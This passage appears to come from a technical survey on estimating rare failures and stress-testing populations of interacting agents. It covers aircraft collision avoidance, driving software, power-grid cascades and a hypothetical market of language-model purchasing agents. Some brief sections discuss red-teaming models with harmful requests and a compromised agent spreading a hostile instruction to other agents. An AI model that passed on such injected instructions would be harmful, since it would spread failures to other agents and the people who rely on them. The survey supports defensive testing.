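| At random | $2.14 \cdot 10^{-5}$ | 91.2% | 0.18 times |

Grouping by toxicity alone did worse than plain sampling, because the first few words of a story give little sign of how it will end. The model's internal activations gave an earlier signal, but even with the best grouping the estimates had a standard deviation of $2.00 \cdot 10^{-5}$, larger than the probability itself. The idealised formula for adaptive splitting predicts an error of about 10% for the same number of partial runs. A twofold gain is modest for a failure this rare, and one setting that used activations did no better than plain sampling.

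Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, on harmful requests. In the three categories they report in detail, the reference probabilities ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%. For the rarest category, the estimates varied less than half as much as expected from plain sampling with the same 1,024 answers, and for the other two they varied about as much. These comparisons are rough because each category had only five repetitions.

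The weighted samples remain useful if testers redefine failure. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the event about seven times as likely. The samples still gave estimates within 1% to 14% of the reference. Two methods that had trained a proposal distribution for the original event gave estimates that were 58% and 61% too low, because they had concentrated on stories above the old threshold. The market's testers are likely to revise their failure event several times, so reusing samples could save them a good deal of computation.

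### Splitting or tilting a population of agents

Bréhier calls importance sampling intrusive because it changes the probabilities in the simulation. Splitting does not require finding a good proposal distribution, which *Short-Term Reliability Evaluation of Generating Systems Using Fixed-Effort Generalized Splitting* (2020) counts as an advantage in its application to power generation. The advantage is larger with agents. Tilting the probabilities of 100 agents at each of 50 steps can make the importance weights useless. Splitting leaves the agents' probabilities unchanged and needs no token probabilities from the model provider. It also works on failures that begin with an unlucky reply from a healthy agent.

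Importance sampling works better than splitting when the failure depends on a single rare trigger, such as a provider outage. Testers can also combine the two methods. Suppose an outage happens in one run out of 1,000, and the market fails in one out of 1,000 runs with an outage and never without one. Testers can force an outage in every run, use splitting to estimate the probability of failure after an outage, and multiply the result by 0.001. With three levels, each reached with probability 0.1 from the one before, and 1,000 runs per level, the relative error is about 16% under ideal conditions. *Sequential Importance Sampling and Resampling for Dynamic Portfolio Credit Risk* uses a similar combination for large loan losses.

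Splitting also needs runs that testers can save, copy and restart. Language models are fairly convenient here, because a model's reply depends only on its fixed weights, the text it receives and the random choice of words. Liu and colleagues' experiments show that one can copy an unfinished text and continue it in many ways. Testers of the market would have to save each agent's conversation and notes, the messages in transit, the open orders, the suppliers' stock and the step number. The bank-run game would be even simpler to start with, because it has only 15 conversations and one set of accounts. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on a population of agents.

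Several common set-ups would prevent multilevel splitting. If an agent's memory sits on the provider's servers, testers may have no way to copy it. If an agent uses a live website or sends real e-mails, restoring the agents' memories doesn't undo the effects outside the simulation, so every outside tool needs a simulated version that testers can reset. If the provider updates the model between two levels, the copies no longer come from the same system as the originals. Testers also have to keep word choice random and give each copy a new seed. Otherwise, if no new disturbances occur after the copy, all 1,000 runs at a level would repeat the same few runs.

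## From two aircraft to many interacting agents

Most of the searches described so far put one or two copies of the system under test into each run. Lee and colleagues also applied adaptive stress testing to encounters between three aircraft, all carrying ACAS X. They ran 100 searches of 1,000 iterations each, and 25 found a near mid-air collision. The 25 in 100 isn't comparable with the 18 in 100 for two aircraft, because the two-aircraft searches had twice as many iterations and started from positions based on radar data. The three aircraft started on a circle and would all have met about 40 seconds later if nobody had intervened.

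Several of the 25 failures repeated patterns seen in two-aircraft encounters, such as sudden manoeuvres or crossing in altitude at a bad moment, and the third aircraft usually made them worse. In one failure, an aircraft had to avoid another below it while a third descended from above, and Lee and colleagues aren't sure that any good solution existed.

Another group of failures requires at least three aircraft. When ACAS X advises a pilot, it also sends a message to nearby aircraft so that two of them don't both climb or both descend. These messages coordinate each pair separately, so with three aircraft, one may receive conflicting messages because it should pass above one neighbour and below the other. It then stays level and the others go around it. In the failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, which happens if A is to pass above B, B above C, and C above A. ACAS X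 then asked all three pilots to keep the same vertical rate, and the aircraft closed in on each other without gaining any vertical separation.

Three pairs with two possible directions each give eight combinations. Six of them put the aircraft in a consistent order and two form a circle. ACAS X doesn't pick directions at random, so real circles are much rarer than two in eight. The developers of ACAS X already knew about the problem and were working on it, as were the developers of the older system, TCAS.

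In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) define a coordination failure as one that arises from incompatible choices among agents that can each act well on their own. The circle of three aircraft fits this definition because each pair has a sensible agreement, so it is a useful check on any shortcut that reduces the computation needed to search a large population.

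### Solving one pair at a time

One shortcut is to split a large scene into pairs. In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) simulated a self-driving car turning left onto a two-lane road while other cars approach. Every 0.18 seconds, each of the other cars may brake, accelerate, switch its turn signal or change whether it will turn. The disturbance model gives each car a 97.6% probability of doing none of these.

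They calculate the committor $v(s)$, the probability that a run in state $s$ goes on to fail. The calculation starts from the collisions, where $v$ is 1, and works backwards:

$$v(s) = \sum_x p(x \mid s)\, v(s'),$$

where $s'$ is the state that disturbance $x$ leads to. With $v$ known, the search picks each disturbance with probability

$$\pi(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\, v(s')}{v(s)}.$$

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer prove that this rule produces failures in their true proportions, so it is the ideal proposal distribution for importance sampling.

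The difficulty is the number of states. After rounding, one car has 900 possible states, so two cars have 810,000 and five cars have about $6 \cdot 10^{14}$. For the five-car scene, they therefore solved four small problems, each with the tested car and one other, and combined the solutions:

$$\tilde{v}(s) = w_0(s)\,v_{\text{base}}(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i(s)\,v_i(s_i).$$

$v_i$ is the solution for pair $i$, and $s_i$ is the part of the state that describes that pair. A neural network sets the weights $w_i$, which depend on the state and add up to 1. Another network, $v_{\text{base}}$, learns its own estimate from runs of the full five-car simulation. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision.

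| Method | Two cars | Five cars |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 0.8% | 0.11% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.9% | 0.27% |
| All disturbances equally likely | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Backward calculation, with fusion for five cars | 16.7% | 22.2% |

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer describe the gain over their importance sampling baselines as one to two orders of magnitude. This holds for the cross-entropy method, but making all disturbances equally likely finds a third as many failures as their method does with two cars and a seventh as many with five, though these failures are much less plausible. With an exact $v$, every run that started where a collision was possible would fail, so the 22% also shows how rough the combined estimate still is.

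The learned correction lets the estimate give more weight to whichever pair matters at the moment, and $v_{\text{base}}$ could in principle represent failures that no pair contains. The experiments don't include a version without the correction, so its share of the gain is unknown. Some correction is needed even if the other cars act independently. If each of four cars had a 10% chance of hitting the tested car, the chance of at least one hitting it would be 34%, but a weighted average of the four pair solutions can't exceed 10%.

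The circle of aircraft would be harder still. Each pair alone is nearly safe, so every $v_i$ is close to zero, and so is any average of them. Only $v_{\text{base}}$ could capture the danger, but it is trained on runs guided by the current estimate, which steers them away from the circle. The decomposition also centres on one tested vehicle. For aircraft A, it would cover A with B and A with C, but omit the agreement between B and C that completes the circle. Testers could solve triples instead, but a market of 100 agents has 161,700 triples, compared with 4,950 pairs.

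Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer also let only one of the other cars act at each step, which cuts the possible disturbances from $7^4 = 2{,}401$ to 28. They acknowledge that this reduces the complexity of the failures the search can find. The limit may matter little on the road, where a second car can act 0.18 seconds later. Their example from the five-car scene needs only one other car, which signals a turn but drives straight, so the tested car pulls out too early. In the market of purchasing agents, however, orders placed in the same step all arrive before any agent sees the price move, so ruling out simultaneous disturbances could hide real failures.

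### Treating agents as interchangeable

If the market's 100 agents are interchangeable, it doesn't matter which of them reads a false message, only how many do. Testers can then describe the disturbances in one step by eleven counts that add up to 100: the number of agents with no disturbance, the number with a wrong price, and so on. This leaves

$$\binom{110}{10} \approx 4.7 \cdot 10^{13}$$

possibilities instead of $11^{100}$, or about $1.4 \cdot 10^{104}$.

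Memory breaks this symmetry after the first step, because an agent that has read a false message differs from one that hasn't. After two steps, each agent has one of 121 histories, and the number of possible counts of agents with each history rises to about $4 \cdot 10^{64}$. Over a whole run, symmetry can reduce the number of disturbance sequences by at most a factor of $100!$, the number of ways to reorder the agents, which shortens it from 5,207 digits to 5,049.

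Symmetry is much more useful if the search considers only a few faults. When each of three agents suffers one disturbance at any step, there are about $2 \cdot 10^{13}$ combinations, which symmetry reduces to 21 million. That is still too many to try at five dollars per run, but a search guided by a good score function would have a million times fewer options than it would without symmetry.

Roles and network positions break the symmetry from the start. If the agents run on five different models, with 20 agents each, the number of counts in the first step grows from $4.7 \cdot 10^{13}$ to about $2.4 \cdot 10^{37}$. An agent whose messages reach 60 others isn't interchangeable with one whose messages nobody reads. Testers can group agents with the same model, role and number of contacts, but this might merge agents that differ in some way that matters.

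In the three-aircraft case, relabelling the aircraft is harmless and reduces the eight combinations of directions to two patterns, the consistent order and the circle. Keeping only the counts of each instruction would hide the failure, because both patterns contain three instructions to pass above and three to pass below, one of each from every pair. The patterns differ in who sent which message to whom.

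### Fewer agents and fewer learners

Testers can also begin with a small population. A run with ten purchasing agents costs about 50 cents instead of five dollars, and there are 120 ways to choose three faulty agents out of ten. Testers might search markets of three agents, then ten, then 30, and replay the disturbances from each failure in the full market to see whether it fails too. They would have to shrink the suppliers' stock in proportion, because otherwise ten agents could hardly affect prices.

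Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, present EVITA, a tool that uses an evolutionary algorithm to favour scenarios with many different interactions and as few self-driving cars as possible. To detect an interaction, EVITA compares a car's planned path with the one it planned a step earlier. If the path has changed markedly and another car, a traffic light or a road sign probably caused the change, EVITA counts an interaction and records the direction of the change. They report that EVITA triggers a greater variety of interactions than DoppelTest, an earlier tool for scenarios with several self-driving cars.

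Another way to simplify the problem is to keep all the agents but have a few coordinated learners control the disturbances. In *MARL-OT*, Liang and Zheng (2025) train the cars around the tested car to approach and surround it. Training takes about 15 minutes because it uses a simplified world without roads. Once a car is in position in the full simulation, a rule-based program takes over and makes it brake or change lanes in ways known from real pre-crash situations. Liang and Zheng report a safety violation rate up to 136.2% higher than the best earlier method's. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of test methods for driving software, reports that practitioners found this approach highly relevant to their work.

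*KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) allows at most three hostile cars. One is meant to cause the collision, and up to two others block the tested car's escape routes without touching it. This makes each crash easy to explain. The attack succeeded in 92.6% of tests, but the tested car was replaying its recorded drive. Against controllers that react to traffic, revising the failed attacks raised the success rate by 7 to 14 percentage points. The method rejects scenarios in which the tested car hits more than one vehicle, so it isn't designed to find pile-ups, the closest road equivalent of a systemic failure.

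In the market, three learners could each disturb one agent per step. Each would choose from only 1,001 options, but together they could cause three faults at once. Since all three receive the same reward when prices triple, it's hard to tell which of them contributed. Gross and colleagues also describe this difficulty for agents trained on a shared reward. The reward should include the joint log-likelihood of the disturbances. Otherwise the learners will coordinate and find failures that independent faults would almost never cause.

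One learner could also give a whole group of agents the same disturbance. With ten groups of ten agents, there are $11^{10}$, or about 26 billion, combinations per step. Shared disturbances suit common causes such as an outage at a model provider, but they would work badly for the three aircraft, because giving them all the same climb leaves their relative altitudes unchanged.

### Cars that react to one another

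Most driving tests put one self-driving car in scripted traffic. Cavaleri and colleagues give an example in which the tested car avoids a scripted car. When a second self-driving car replaces the scripted one, with the same starting points and destinations, the two collide because each reacts to the other. The testing platform in *Drivora* (2026) can run the same driving software in several cars, and its demonstration includes a deadlock among them.

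Scripted traffic can also exaggerate the danger. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026) trained a car together with 12 pedestrians. This led to 30% fewer collisions than training the car alone, as the pedestrians learned to wait when the car approached at speed. Jaywalking made up 13% of crossings and 62% of collisions. If all the collisions happened during crossings, a jaywalker was about 11 times as likely to be hit as someone who crossed normally.

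Larger scenes can reveal problems that short scripted scenarios miss. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes a car that drove laps among many background vehicles. At one intersection it stopped during a left turn on a green light and blocked traffic, because the software that predicts other vehicles' paths ignored traffic lights. The fault appeared in a test with many vehicles, but a single car waiting at a red light would probably be enough to reproduce it.

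Some "multi-agent" testing has only one car under test. In Gu, Koufos and colleagues (2026), *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems*, the agents are testing programs that create disturbances, check the car's behaviour and decide what to try next. On a simulated highway, cooperating programs found 52 failures per 100 scenarios, compared with 14 when the programs didn't share results and 12 for a single program. On a roundabout, the corresponding rates were 52, 58 and 38. Each setting had only 50 iterations, so the difference between 52 and 58 could easily be chance.

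Gross and colleagues' method, DisQ, chooses tests by comparing how much reward the agents expect. Agents trained on a shared reward should roughly agree, so DisQ runs a test only if their estimates differ widely in the starting state. Comparing the estimates requires no simulation. In most of the settings they tried, DisQ found more failures than random or evolutionary testing alone. It needs numerical estimates from inside each agent, which language models don't provide, and it misses disagreements that develop later. Testers of the market could ask each agent what price it expects and prioritize runs in which the answers diverge.

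Nobody seems to have published an adaptive stress test of a large population of language-model agents. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026) comes fairly close, but it measures how teams of language models respond to stress and doesn't search for failures. Chakraborty and colleagues' search for bad prompts tested one model at a time. The largest published adaptive stress test in which several copies of the tested system interact appears to be the one with three aircraft.

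### Whether small populations are enough

The case for small simulations would be much stronger if most systemic failures already appeared in them. An argument for this has three premises:

1. A few faults are enough to start most systemic failures.
2. A few agents are enough to carry the failure from those faults to its end.
3. A small simulation puts those agents in the same conditions as a large one.

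Software testing offers good evidence that it takes few faults to cause a failure. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and other software. One or two conditions triggered most of the failures, and none needed more than six. But these findings cover conditions inside a single program. A small trigger, such as a false message to three purchasing agents, may still need another 50 agents to turn it into a price spike.

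Whether a few agents are enough to reproduce a failure depends on which agents interact. If every pair of aircraft exchanges messages, any contradiction about which aircraft passes above which can be shown with just three of them. Suppose there is a longer circle in which A is to pass above B, B above C, and so on back to A. If C is to pass above A, then A, B and C already form a circle. If A is to pass above C, leaving out B gives a shorter circle, and repeating the step eventually leaves three. When agents interact only with their neighbours, a failure may need all of them. For example, ten agents in a ring can deadlock, each waiting for a reply from the next, and removing any one of them ends the deadlock.

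A more common obstacle is that some failures need a critical mass of agents. In the bank-run game described earlier, the bank has 15 depositors and becomes insolvent at the ninth withdrawal, so a test with five depositors at the same bank would never show a failure. If testers also shrink the bank to a third of its size, it becomes insolvent at the third withdrawal, and the failure can occur but at the wrong rate. If each depositor withdrew independently with a probability of 20%, the small bank would fail in 5.8% of runs and the large one in 0.08%.

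Congestion and herding make it doubtful that a small simulation reproduces the conditions of a large one. Suppose each agent makes at most one call per step to a shared tool that can handle 50. One hundred agents can overload it, but ten can't unless testers cut its capacity to, say, five. Testers can scale down only the limits they know about. Herding can't be scaled in the same way, because an agent may ignore two early buyers but follow 60. If testers tell it that 60 agents are buying in a market of ten, the message is false and they are no longer testing the same situation.

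So small populations seem well suited to finding triggers and contradictions among a few agents, but not failures that depend on having many agents, and it would be sensible to divide the budget. With $10,000, testers could run 10,000 markets of ten agents and 1,000 full markets. They could use some of the full runs to replay failures from the small ones and the rest to search for jams and stampedes directly.

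## The smallest set of faults that starts a cascade

Small markets can reveal which faults start a failure, but a failing run often contains dozens of faults, most of which may be irrelevant to the outcome. A *trigger set* is a set of initial faults or compromised agents that is enough to start a cascade. It is *minimal* if no smaller part of it is enough, and *minimum* if no trigger set is smaller.

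Suppose prices triple when agents 7 and 31 receive false messages, and also when agents 20, 45 and 88 lose their memories in the same step. If no part of either set is enough to triple prices, both sets are minimal, but only the pair can be the minimum, because it is smaller. Developers can use minimal sets to decide what to repair, and the size of the minimum set is the number of agents an attacker has to control.

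### A cascade among six agents

In the *threshold model*, agent $i$ gives each contact $j$ a weight $w_{ij}$ and has a threshold $\theta_i$. It fails at the next step if

$$\sum_{j \text{ has failed}} w_{ij} \ge \theta_i,$$

and it never recovers. In a market, "failing" might mean joining a buying panic. Here is a network of six agents:

| Agent | Contacts it watches (weight) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
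| A | C (1), D (1) | 2 |
| B | None | 1 |
| C | A (1), B (1) | 2 |
| D | A (1), B (1) | 2 |
| E | A (1), B (1), F (2) | 2 |
| F | C (1), D (1), E (1) | 3 |

If A or B fails alone, it puts a weight of 1 on C, D and E, and nothing else fails. If A and B both fail, C, D and E reach their thresholds at step 1 and F follows at step 2, so the whole network goes down. B, C and D together also bring down the whole network, in three steps. That set is minimal because no smaller part of it is enough, but it has one more member than the minimum set, A and B.

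### When no fault can spread

In *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, Harris and Topaz (2026) apply this model to institutions whose members harm others only under pressure. Part of the pressure comes from rules and incentives and doesn't depend on what colleagues do. They subtract this part from each member's threshold to get $\theta_i$.

Harris and Topaz prove that a single failed agent $j$ starts no cascade if and only if $w_{ij} < \theta_i$ for every other agent $i$. At the first step, $j$ is the only failed agent, so the pressure on agent $i$ is $w_{ij}$. If no agent reaches its threshold, the second step starts from the same state as the first, and nothing changes after that. If some agent reaches its threshold, it fails, and Harris and Topaz count even one further failure as a cascade.

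The same argument covers larger groups. Let $T_k(i)$ be the sum of the $k$ largest weights that agent $i$ gives to its contacts, which is the most pressure any $k$ failed agents can put on it. It is impossible for a group of up to $k$ agents to start a cascade if and only if $T_k(i) < \theta_i$ for every agent $i$. For ten faults among 100 agents, this means computing 100 sums instead of checking $1.7 \cdot 10^{13}$ groups.

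In the six-agent network, only E violates the condition for withstanding a single fault, because F alone puts a weight of 2 on E. If E's owner lowered that weight to 1, the network would withstand any one fault. It would still not withstand two, since A, C, D and E can each reach a threshold of 2.

The condition is strict because it counts F bringing down E as a cascade, just like A and B bringing down the whole network. A network can therefore violate the condition and still be far from a systemic failure. Testers also need to know every weight and threshold to apply it.

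### Picking the worst fault first

*Greedy selection* finds the fault that spreads furthest, keeps it, then finds the fault that adds most to the spread, and so on. Choosing three faulty agents out of 100 this way takes 297 simulations, compared with 161,700 for trying every triple.

It works well if the spread has diminishing returns, meaning that a fault adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains it. If $\sigma(S)$ is the number of agents that end up failing when the agents in $S$ fail first, the condition is

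$$\sigma(S \cup \{u\}) - \sigma(S) \;\ge\; \sigma(T \cup \{u\}) - \sigma(T) \quad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T.$$

Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos showed in 2003 that the average spread has this property when the agents' thresholds are random, within certain limits. Greedy selection then reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible spread, as Ma (2020) recounts in *Influence Maximization Under Generic Threshold-based Non-submodular Model*.

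The 63% follows from diminishing returns. Suppose the best set has $k$ faults. Adding all of them to the current set would close the whole gap to the best spread, so at least one of them alone closes at least $1/k$ of the gap. After $k$ picks, the remaining gap is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the best spread, which is always below 37%.

This guarantee does not hold when thresholds are fixed. In the six-agent network, B brings down no other agent if it fails first, but four others if A has already failed. Greedy selection starts with F, because F also brings down E and every other agent fails alone. Any second pick raises the total to three, whereas choosing A and B would bring down all six. If another thousand agents watched A and B as C does, the best pair would bring down 1,006 agents and greedy selection would still get three.

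Ma gives an example with 19 agents, in which each agent fails once two of its neighbours have failed. No single fault spreads, so greedy selection has no basis for choosing the first fault. The most damaging pair of initial faults makes three more agents fail, and it takes five to make all 19 fail.

Finding the minimum set is even harder. According to *Discovering Small Target Sets in Social Networks* (Cordasco, Mecchia and colleagues, 2016), Chen proved that an efficient algorithm probably can't come close to the minimum in every network. The gap between the size of the set such an algorithm returns and the true minimum can grow faster than any power of the logarithm of the number of agents.

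Chen's result concerns worst-case networks, and Cordasco and colleagues offer a fast method that often does well. It goes through the agents one by one and tracks how many more of each agent's contacts must fail to bring it down. If an agent has too few contacts left to bring it down, it joins the trigger set. If an agent needs no more failures, it fails, and each of its contacts then needs one fewer. If neither applies, the method sets aside an agent that the others should be able to bring down. On trees, rings and fully connected networks, the method always finds a minimum trigger set. *On Finding Small Sets that Influence Large Networks* (Cordasco, Gargano and Rescigno, 2016) extends it to one-way connections. Both versions require every agent's threshold but no simulation.

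### Cutting down a large failing set

Testers who don't know the thresholds can start with far too many faults and remove them. In Eppstein and Hines (2012), *A “Random Chemistry” Algorithm for Identifying Multiple Contingencies that Initiate Cascading Failure*, the faults are outages of power lines and transformers:

1. Simulate 80 random outages at once. If the grid survives, draw another 80.
2. Pick 40 of the 80 at random and simulate only those. If the grid survives, try a different 40. After 20 unsuccessful tries, start again from step 1.
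3. Keep shrinking the set in the same way, by half at first and by a third once it has 20 members, until five outages remain.
4. Remove outages one at a time until the set is minimal.

Clarfeld and Eppstein (2019), in *Group-Testing on Hypergraphs*, point out that searching random subsets of outages for a small trigger set is a form of group testing, in which one test covers many candidates. A single simulation of 80 outages tests 3,160 pairs and 82,160 triples. A random half of the 80 contains a given pair about one time in four, so a few tries are usually enough to find a half that contains it. A random half contains a given set of five only about one time in 37, which is why the method finds small trigger sets most easily.

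Eppstein and Hines tested random chemistry on a model of the Polish grid with 2,896 lines and transformers. A run counted as a failure if at least 10% of the buses lost their connection to the main part of the grid. They had adjusted the model so that no single outage could cause a failure. On average, each attempt took 48 simulations, and finding a trigger set took 1.57 attempts.

| Outages in the set | Simulations per set, random chemistry | Simulations per set, random search | Different sets found |
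|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 151 | 12,476 | 336 |
| 3 | 251 | about 150,000 | 25,059 |
| 4 | 471 | not estimated | 95,677 |
| 5 | 1,884 | not estimated | 27,171 |

The 336 pairs are probably all there are, because more than 700,000 further successful attempts found no new pairs. When the search ended, most of the sets of four and five it was finding were still new, so many more must exist. One line or transformer appeared in 112 of the 336 pairs.

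Engineers often screen for dangerous lines by how much power they carry. If Eppstein and Hines had ignored everything that carried less than 50 megawatts, they would have missed 12% of the pairs and 83% of the sets of five. Market testers might make the same mistake if they disturbed only the agents that trade most.

Trigger sets can also yield an estimate of risk. If outages are independent, the probability that at least the members of a set fail is the product of their individual probabilities. *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry* (Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein, 2014) multiplies this probability by the size of the resulting blackout, counting only blackouts of at least 5% of the load. It then adds up the results for pairs and triples and scales them up for the sets the search hasn't found. After a million simulations, the 95% interval for the expected loss on the Polish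 grid was 50.07 to 50.36 kilowatts, compared with 44.54 to 62.84 for plain Monte Carlo. After 20 million simulations, the random chemistry average was 50.48, just outside the earlier interval, because the estimated number of triples had changed.

Their list of trigger sets also showed where repairs would help most. Halving the outage probabilities of three lines would reduce the risk by a third. The sums leave out common-cause failures, which would make some sets much more likely than the product of their lines' outage probabilities.

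Grid engineers can also rule out sets of faults by proving them harmless. Kaplunovich and Turitsyn (2013), in *Fast selection of N-2 contingencies for online security assessment*, certified 99.9% of all double outages on a Polish grid model as safe after two rounds of filtering. Their method relies on the equations of power flow, and nobody has comparable equations for a market of language models.

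### Delta debugging

Software developers use a similar method, *delta debugging*, to find which part of an input crashes a program. As Zeller describes it in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, the method splits the input in two and tests each half. If one half still causes the crash, the search continues with that half. Otherwise, the method cuts the input into smaller pieces and tests each piece, as well as the input without that piece. It stops when removing any single remaining element would prevent the crash.

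In one of Zeller's examples, an input has eight elements, and the failure occurs only when elements 1, 7 and 8 are all present. Delta debugging found these three in 19 tests, while trying every subset would take 254. For a crash in the Mozilla web browser, the method reduced 95 user actions to three and an 896-line web page to the one line needed to cause the crash. The two reductions took 139 tests and 35 minutes in total.

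For an input with $n$ elements, Zeller puts the number of tests at $\log_2 n$ in the best case and $n^2 + 3n$ in the worst. For 80 faults in the market, that is about seven runs at best and 6,640 at worst, which would cost $35 and $33,200 at $5 a run.

The stopping rule leaves open the possibility that the crash would still occur with two faults removed at once. This cannot happen if adding faults never prevents a failure. If a smaller part of the set were enough to cause the crash, testers could add back all but one of the other faults and the run would still fail, so the search would have found a single fault to remove.

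Random chemistry also assumes that a large set containing a trigger set will fail. Rezaei and colleagues checked this assumption by adding every possible third outage to every dangerous pair. The third outage changed the blackout size by between −1.9% and +0.9% in the middle 80% of cases. The assumption raised their overall risk estimate by only 0.6%.

Elimination is less safe in a market. If two false messages start a panic, an outage that stops the 30 most excitable agents might end it, so prices would triple with two faults but not with three. Harris and Topaz extend their no-cascade condition to agents whose failure lowers the pressure on others, but elimination could still discard a real trigger set because an extra fault that looked harmless stopped the cascade.

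### When each failure causes more than one other

If a single failed contact can be enough to bring an agent down, a *branching process* is a more natural model. Each failed agent causes $R$ further failures on average, each of those causes $R$ more, and so on. If $R$ is below 1, the expected total is

$$1 + R + R^2 + \ldots = \frac{1}{1-R},$$

or five failures for $R = 0.8$ and 20 for $R = 0.95$. If $R$ is above 1, the outbreak can grow until few unaffected agents are left.

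Suppose a compromised agent posts a hostile instruction in a channel with ten readers, and each reader falls for it with probability $p$ and passes it on to ten new readers. Each compromised agent then compromises $R = 10p$ others on average, so an outbreak needs $p$ above 10%. Even with $p$ at 20%, about one outbreak in six dies out by chance. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) applied published success rates for such instructions and concluded that one compromised trading agent can start an outbreak in a channel with ten readers, even if the agents run on the model that resisted best in a test called LivePI.

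Harris and Topaz derive a similar number from the threshold model. In a large population where no agent has much more influence than any other, the pressure on each agent is roughly $\alpha H$, where $H$ is the share of agents that have failed and $\alpha$ is the pressure on an agent when all the others have failed. If $f(0)$ is the density of thresholds just above zero, the failure of a small share $H$ causes a further share of about $\alpha f(0) H$ to fail, so $\alpha f(0)$ plays the role of $R$. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 10, $f(0)$ is 0.1, and small shocks grow when $\alpha$ is above 10.

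This condition applies only to small shocks. Suppose instead that the thresholds are spread evenly between 1 and 11 and $\alpha$ is 20. No agent has a threshold near zero, so $R$ is zero, but a large enough shock still brings down every agent. With 100 agents, each failure adds a pressure of 0.2. Four failures create a pressure of 0.8 and cause no others. Six create a pressure of 1.2, which brings down about two more agents, and the cascade then speeds up until all have failed. The *critical mass*, the number of initial failures needed for the cascade to take off, is just over five.

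The branching model has the same weakness on the six-agent network, where it can't represent two faults that matter only together. F brings down one other agent and the rest bring down none, so $R$ is one sixth and the model predicts about 1.2 failures in total. Rezaei and colleagues also note that branching models are efficient but can't show how much each outage contributes to the risk.

### Agents whose thresholds nobody knows

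A language model doesn't come with a threshold for joining a cascade, and knowing a group's average threshold would not be enough to predict how far a cascade spreads. Harris and Topaz give an example of ten agents who each join once enough others have. If their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, all ten join, one after another. If five have a threshold of 0 and five a threshold of 9, the average is the same but only five join. In the first group, raising the second agent's threshold from 1 to 2 would stop the cascade after one agent.

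Testers can estimate the thresholds by experiment. They can save an agent's conversation, insert a report that a certain number of its contacts have ordered early, from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, and measure how often the agent then orders early too. With 100 replies at each of the eleven levels, that takes 1,100 model calls per agent, or about $110 for all 100 agents at a tenth of a cent per call.

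The result will probably be a curve, because the replies are partly random. An agent that panics in 2% of replies looks stable, but if it faces the same choice at each of 50 steps and the replies are independent, it has a 64% chance of panicking at least once. The curve also depends on context. In Harris and Topaz's terms, a rising price is pressure that exists whatever the other agents do, so thresholds measured in a calm market will be too high once prices start to climb. Rewording the report could also shift the curve.

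Random replies also complicate elimination. Suppose five faults remain, two of them are irrelevant, and the other three make prices triple in 80% of runs. If testers remove the irrelevant faults one at a time and run the market once after each removal, there is a 36% chance that at least one will wrongly appear essential. Running each test up to three times, and dropping the fault if prices triple in any run, reduces this to under 2%. But a set that causes a failure in only 5% of runs then has a 14% chance of passing as a trigger set. Testers therefore have to decide how often a set must cause the failure to count as a trigger.

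Despite these problems, elimination seems the most promising of these methods for the market, because it needs only the outcome of each run. If the market behaved like the Polish grid, which is a big assumption, finding a trigger set of three agents for one kind of fault would take about 250 runs, or $1,250. Running every triple once would cost about $800,000.

Testers can measure the critical mass more directly by instructing a fixed number of agents to order early whatever happens and recording how often the others follow. Ten runs each with 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 such agents would cost $250. The critical mass will probably differ from model to model, as the effect of coalitions did in Fu and colleagues' bank-run game. If all the agents run on one model, an update from its provider could also shift every threshold at once, and testers would have to measure the critical mass again.

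## Language models as writers of stress scenarios

The searches described so far choose among disturbances that testers have listed, such as the eleven possibilities for each purchasing agent at each step. A language model can instead propose a whole situation in words. For example, a supplier's factory closes, a garbled report of the closure reaches three agents, and the price feed freezes before anyone can check it. This scenario changes over 100 disturbances at once, and they make each other worse. A search that changed one disturbance at a time could reach the same combination only if the score improved with each change.

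The model also draws on its training text about bank runs, panics and badly run organisations. Some of this probably applies to AI agents. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorts the risks it studies into three categories that resemble common failures of human organisations, such as following the majority or deferring to a leader when the evidence is mixed.

People have long written stress scenarios. As *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) explains, US supervisors subject banks' portfolios to "severe but plausible" economic scenarios and ask whether the bank survives. A program can now write a scenario, check the result and try again.

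### The loop

In the market of 100 purchasing agents, the loop might go like this:

1. *Read the design.* The model reads the agents' instructions, the simulator's rules and the list of disturbances.
2. *Propose a weakness.* It suggests that agents can't tell a new report from a repeated one.
3. *Write a scenario.* At step 5, agents 7, 31 and 88 receive a false message about a shortage.
4. *Run it.* The simulator carries out the scenario.
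5. *Judge the log.* The price peaked at 17. Twenty-two agents ordered early, and the others waited because the price feed had barely moved.
6. *Revise.* The next scenario also freezes the feed at step 4, so that the calm prices can't reassure anyone.

STELLAR, described earlier, used a language model to word requests, but an evolutionary algorithm chose what each request was about. Here the language model also makes that choice. At five dollars per run, 200 rounds would cost $1,000, plus the cost of the model calls for writing scenarios and reading logs.

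### Testing teams of agents with coverage

*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies part of this loop to small applications in which several language-model agents work together. One application, ShortsMaker, produces videos with agents acting as script writer, voice actor, graphic designer and director. The director is supposed to end the run after assembling the video, but the settings don't let any agent speak twice in a row, so the run never ends.

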